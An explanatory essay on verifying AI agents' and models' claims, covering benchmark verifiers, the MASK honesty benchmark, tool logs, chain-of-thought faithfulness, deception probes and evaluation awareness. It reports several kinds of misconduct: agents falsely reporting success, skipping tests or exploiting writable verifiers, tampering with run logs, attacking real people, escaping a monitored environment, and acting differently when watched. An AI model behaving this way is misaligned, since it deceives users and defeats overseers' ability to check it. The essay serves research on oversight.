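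Logs are still necessary for checking requirements that leave no trace in the final state. Four of the 25 CodeActionBench tasks depend on an event during the attempt. A bell, for instance, looks the same after someone has rung it. A refund policy may require the agent to get the customer's confirmation first, but the payment record won't show whether it did. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which agents broke procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark.

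The agent may also be able to change the evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that solved no tasks but got a perfect score on three well-known benchmarks, because the official verifiers ran their tests in a place the agent could modify and accepted the output. As with a shop that invents orders in its own sales log, a checker should use records that the agent can't write to, such as the bank's list of refunds. It should also keep the initial copy of the files and the verifier itself out of the agent's reach.

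Even with sound evidence, a check can miss requirements that the written task leaves out. One Reddit user reported that an agent asked to make some failing tests pass marked them to be skipped. A verifier that looks only for failing tests would pass that work, unless its author had thought to require that the tests run. Veritas is meant to supply some of these unwritten requirements from a library of 19,603 rules, most of them about finance and law. The coding agent searches the library when the verifier will be able to see the trajectory. On the customer-service tasks, removing the library lowered kappa from 0.79 to 0.47.

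Checks written by people can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from a coding benchmark and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. Cui and colleagues found that, of the runs their verifier passed, the benchmark's test scripts counted 79.2% as successes and people counted 94.0%, because the scripts had rejected some correct work. A mismatch between an agent's report and an official verdict is therefore a reason to check the verifier as well as the agent.

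### A false report and a lie

If the verifier is right, a mismatch proves that the agent's report was false, but not that the agent lied. Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it, and the final state of a database doesn't show what the agent believed or intended. Chen and colleagues similarly note that a failed episode in their household tests doesn't identify a single internal cause.

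Much of the evidence fits carelessness better than lying. The agents in RUIBench usually claimed success without looking again. The fresh judge's results suggest that they could have recognised many of the failures, but not that they did. Advani read the reasoning written by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success, and found that it argued the action *should* have worked, then reported that it had. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Still, if the model had written that the refund failed and that the customer should be told otherwise, that would be much stronger evidence of a lie, similar to James Lane's advance decision to extend its sale.

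A customer who didn't get a refund is equally badly off whatever caused the agent to report that it was issued, and a company can decide how far to trust an agent's reports from the rate of false ones alone. The cause matters more when the company tries to fix the problem. If the agent reported success without checking the result, requiring it to check first may help. If it reported success despite already having evidence that the task had failed, checking again would not help, and the company would need a check that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

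Unlike a shop manager whose sales keep overrunning, an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last can't learn from its earlier false reports, but the company running it can count them. If the company finds that a quarter of the agent's "done" messages are false and keeps passing them on to customers unchecked, it can't call the next false one an honest mistake.

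## Checking AI statements when no outside record exists

A company can check whether its agent issued a refund in its payment records. It has no such record to check when a model states the year a footbridge opened, explains why it recommended one lamp over another, or describes work it did last week on a machine that kept no log. The year may be in an archive, but people who ask the model probably don't have that archive at hand.

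People who test a shop's stock numbers from outside also have no record to check them against. They reload the page to see whether a number changes, and they read the code to see where it comes from. Both methods have rough equivalents for AI models.

### Asking again

Suppose a user asks a model ten times when a footbridge opened. The model answers 1931 five times, 1934 three times and 1928 twice. The bridge opened in only one year, so the user can tell that at least five of the answers are wrong without knowing the right year. Similarly, if two browsers show 6 and 12 of the same lamp left in stock at the same time, at least one count is wrong.

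A tester can measure the disagreement with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of replies that give answer i. The footbridge replies have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so H is about 1.49. H would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. The tester chooses a cut-off and treats answers with a higher H as unreliable.

The tester should ask each question in a fresh conversation. In a continuing one, an earlier answer of 1931 stays in the model's input and the model may repeat it, much as a cookie can keep an invented stock number steady. Most models choose their words partly at random, but a developer can turn the randomness off. The model may then give the same wrong year ten times, so matching answers would not show that the year is right.

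Early detectors of false statements relied on disagreement among a model's answers. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compared each sentence of an answer with several other answers to the same prompt, on the theory that invented details vary more than learned ones. Semantic entropy (Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) groups the answers by meaning before measuring entropy, so "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count as one answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested questions that nobody could yet answer, such as forecasts, by looking for sets of answers that could not all be right.

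Answers can also differ because the question is ambiguous. If the footbridge opened in 1931 and reopened after repairs in 1934, both years are defensible.

### When every answer agrees

If a model gives the same answer every time, it is probably not guessing. A model picking at random between four years would give five matching answers only once in 256 attempts. But a model that learned the wrong year from a widely copied web page will also give five matching answers. Comparing sessions fails in the same way when a shop shows every visitor the same invented stock number.

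Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It knows the answers to 800, has learned false answers to 100, and guesses between four options on the other 100, so it gets about 175 wrong. Asking each question five times and discarding any with conflicting replies removes nearly all the guesses. About 900 answers remain, and 100 of them are wrong. The error rate falls from 17.5% to about 11%, but asking a hundred times would not lower it further, because the model would keep repeating the false answers it has learned.

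Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark* that scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, at first fell as models grew larger, because the larger ones repeated the misconceptions more often. The trend reversed in still larger models. They also found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so consistency alone can't distinguish better knowledge from better-learned mistakes.

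Rewording the question helps a little. A tester might ask how old the footbridge was in 1950, or whether people could cross it in 1930. This catches a model that has memorised a sentence without connecting it to anything else, but not one whose false answers are consistent with each other.

### What a model says under pressure

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to test whether a model that gives a false answer "knows" better, which repeated questions can't reveal. They compare a model's answers when it has a reason to lie with its answers when it has none.

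Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a question whose answer the researchers know, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model first receives a prompt that gives it an incentive to answer falsely, for example by asking for a press statement that would read better with a different figure. The researchers also ask the same question three times in separate prompts without that incentive. For yes-or-no questions, they add two related questions. Another AI model then identifies the claim in each reply, and a program compares the claims.

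Ren and colleagues use the definition of lying given earlier, so they need to know what a model believes. They treat its consistent answer without pressure as its belief, which avoids having to decide whether models believe things as people do. If its answers conflict, they record no belief and therefore no lie. For the poverty example, this gives four results:

| Answer without pressure | Answer under pressure | Result |
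|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | A lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | A lie, although the statement is true |

The last row shows how much MASK differs from a fact check. A tester using the official poverty figures would judge the statement in that row accurate.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. In the ten results they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of the models they show stated its belief under pressure in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

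Newer models score much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on 500 private test cases, the best model scores 96.28% for honesty, compared with 60.07% for GPT-4o. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. The improvement hasn't been steady, as Opus 4.6 had regressed, according to the same summary.

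A score of 96% means that the model didn't lie in 96% of cases. That figure includes replies that dodged the question and cases where the model had no clear belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25% to 35% of responses across models. If the top model is typical in this respect, it stated its belief in only about 61% to 71% of cases. Some of the dodges may also be deceptive. According to a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the test counts lies of omission as evasion, although they too affect what a user believes.

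The benchmark's labels also contain errors. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. This level of disagreement is a reason to give little weight to a gap of one or two points between leading models.

Some of the responses that MASK counts as lies may not be lies. Scale Labs notes that some prompts directly ask the model to take a position it doesn't hold, including about half of those in the disinformation category. A user who asks for a false press release isn't deceived by it, though its readers may be. Ren and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but they don't test what the model intended. MASK shows convincingly that models contradict themselves under pressure, but it doesn't establish that every contradiction is a lie.

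The evidence is strongest in the 27% of private-set cases where the prompt supplies the facts. In these cases, the prompt gives the model confidential information and encourages it to tell the user something else, so the tester can read what the model was told instead of inferring its belief from other answers. In the remaining cases, a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would pass as honest.

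A tester can make the same comparison between a model's answers and its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they used. In simulated replays, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Asking the question repeatedly would have produced consistent, reassuring answers without revealing this behaviour.

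### Records of what the model did

A tool record, which logs every tool the model called and what each call returned, is often the nearest equivalent to a shop's source code. If the model says "I ran the program" but a complete log has no entry for it, the statement is false.

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in the tests. In one conversation, the model said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT. The testers could tell that this was false without checking whether the model's answer was right, because o3 had no laptop.

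An entry in the log is less conclusive than a missing one. It can show that the program ran and what it returned, but a model may still misreport or ignore the result. If a model says "I double-checked the prices," an entry showing that it reopened the price list supports the claim but doesn't show that it compared any prices.

The agent also has to be unable to change the log. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring, says that OpenAI found its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs. A log can settle a claim about a specific action, but someone relying on it alone may still miss what the actions accomplish together. In a simulated test described in the same report, AISI told models to try to leave a restricted environment while a program monitored their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest version of that environment, 45% of the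 attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so the successes came to about 16% of all runs.

When nobody kept a log, the obvious alternative is to ask the model what it did. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o follow-up questions meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers about whether it had just lied matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases they compared.

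Models have been much less forthcoming about cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, when AISI asked models whether they had taken prohibited actions in cybersecurity tests, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o had to answer a narrow question about its last reply, while whether an action was allowed is more open to argument. AISI also warns that its monitor may have missed some cheating, so it treats its count of cases as a lower bound.

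In these tests, the model could usually read the text of what it had done. A model without that text or any stored memory will give the same account of last week's work whatever it did, so that account is ungrounded.

### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Like a shop's source code, this reasoning comes before the message and may show how it was produced. But a browser runs the shop's code line by line, whereas a model's written reasoning is more text from the same process that produces the answer, and it may leave out the factors that determined that answer.

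A model's reasoning can still be incriminating. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini tasks beyond its abilities, such as carrying out a long computation exactly as written. They report that when a model claims to have done such a task, its reasoning frequently reveals deliberate deception. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to give outputs that were misleading in light of its own reasoning. A tester who sees both the reasoning and the output can compare them, as Ren and colleagues compare a statement with a belief.

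Reasoning that contains no admission is much weaker evidence of honesty. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers 16 models that worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours each. It reports many self-serving falsehoods, but no case where an agent wrote that it intended to lie and then did so. The agents may have been careless, or they may have intended to lie without writing it down. Halstead and Westover were looking for requests that provoke deception, which probably explains part of the difference in findings.

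Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones by changing a possible cause and seeing if the answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If a model switched to C when the hint appeared, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the team checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, so the explanations usually left out a real influence on the answer.

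The experiment works because the researchers planted the cause. But when a model explains why it recommended the grey lamp, a tester has to guess what else might have influenced it. Swapping the order of the two lamps and asking again would be a sensible start.

A model may also state a reason that doesn't support its action. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. Someone who reads "these people aren't real" may conclude that the model made an innocent mistake, even though the evidence available to it didn't support the idea. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research on the same weakness, which is greatest when the reasoning is the main clue to bad behavior.

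How much written reasoning can prove depends on whether the model needs to write it. If a model can't solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, that writing must contain much of the solution. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's test with mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working and still solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take the student about six minutes.

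AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These results show what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning.

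### Probes inside the model

While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in them. The usual kind is linear:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot a + b$$

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and b to get a score. Researchers label examples as honest or deceptive, and a training program adjusts w and b until the deceptive examples tend to score higher.

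In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in open models. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

A probe with 90% accuracy would still produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare, as would a browser extension that flags false shop messages. If 50 of 1,000 answers were lies, 95 of the probe's 140 warnings would be wrong.

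Other probes have done better on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on kinds of deception that were not in their training data. But the 2026 paper also describes probes that scored close to zero, meaning they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round.

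Suppose researchers want a probe that detects whether the true answer to a question is yes, and they train it only on a model that answers truthfully. In every training example, the true answer is yes exactly when the model is about to say yes, so the probe may learn to detect what the model is about to say instead. If it does, then whenever the model lies, the probe's output will match the lie rather than the true answer.

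When the researchers trained probes on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases, the score at the model's final layer rose to 1.000, even for a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely in every test case designed to make it do so. That model's activations still contained information about the true answer, although its responses didn't reveal this. The result is encouraging, but the test used an artificial setting and questions with only two possible answers, and most real lies are less clear-cut.

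Building a mixed training set requires knowing which of the model's answers were false, so a probe meant for claims without an outside record still has to be trained on claims that have one. The main uncertainty is then whether the probe also works on claims that can't be checked this way.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses what would have to be true inside a model for this to work. Detection would be easiest if a single feature became active whenever the model deceived. Interrogators similarly look for signs of stress, but this fails with people who lie calmly. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pattern a probe had found and looked for another, and found between 20 and nearly 100 patterns, depending on the model. This gives some reason to doubt that models contain a single deception feature, although many of the patterns may be side effects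 of the same process. Even then, a probe that relies on one pattern could miss a lie that doesn't produce it.

### Models that suspect a test

All these methods use tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. The prediction can fail if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, just as a check on a shop can fail if the shop shows crawlers different pages. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so announcing the check left less evidence to examine.

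Suppose a tester runs a model 500 times and sees no misconduct. If suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of misconduct in such situations is below about 0.6%. But if suspicion fully explains the good behaviour, only the runs without suspicion are informative. At AISI's rate, there would be 20 of those, and with 20 clean runs the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

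The truth could be anywhere between these extremes. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and even if it does reach that conclusion, it may not act differently. It may also have the same suspicion while working for real customers, in which case the test would be more like ordinary use than one might infer from the 96%.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic has tried to measure the link between a model's awareness of being tested and its behaviour. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

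cheema's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report how the choices changed. It seems a fair one, because the effect could go either way. A model that suspects a test might behave unusually well in order to pass it. In the July incident, though, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation and attacked them, so the same suspicion may have made its behaviour worse. A tester who doesn't know the direction can't correct a misconduct rate, even roughly.

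In later tests based on the July incident, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the test, so more tests of the same kind won't show which is correct. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

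The high MASK scores are open to the same doubt. Ren and colleagues avoided names like "John Doe" and "ABC Company" because a model might infer from them that its words would never deceive anyone. Models have become better at recognising tests since then, and we can't tell from an honesty score whether a model told the truth because it is honest or because it recognised the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated. A model that attacks people whenever it wrongly decides they aren't real is dangerous, even if it would not knowingly attack real people.

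Developers can rely less on tests by also examining records of real use, much as a tester can compare the pages a website shows a crawler with those it shows ordinary visitors. If a model contradicts its tool records in 2% of test runs and 2% of real ones, its suspicion that it is being tested probably isn't distorting that result much. The comparison needs customers' consent or strong privacy protection, and it works only for false statements that the records can expose. Real conversations, like tests, provide nothing to check a model's stated reasons against.
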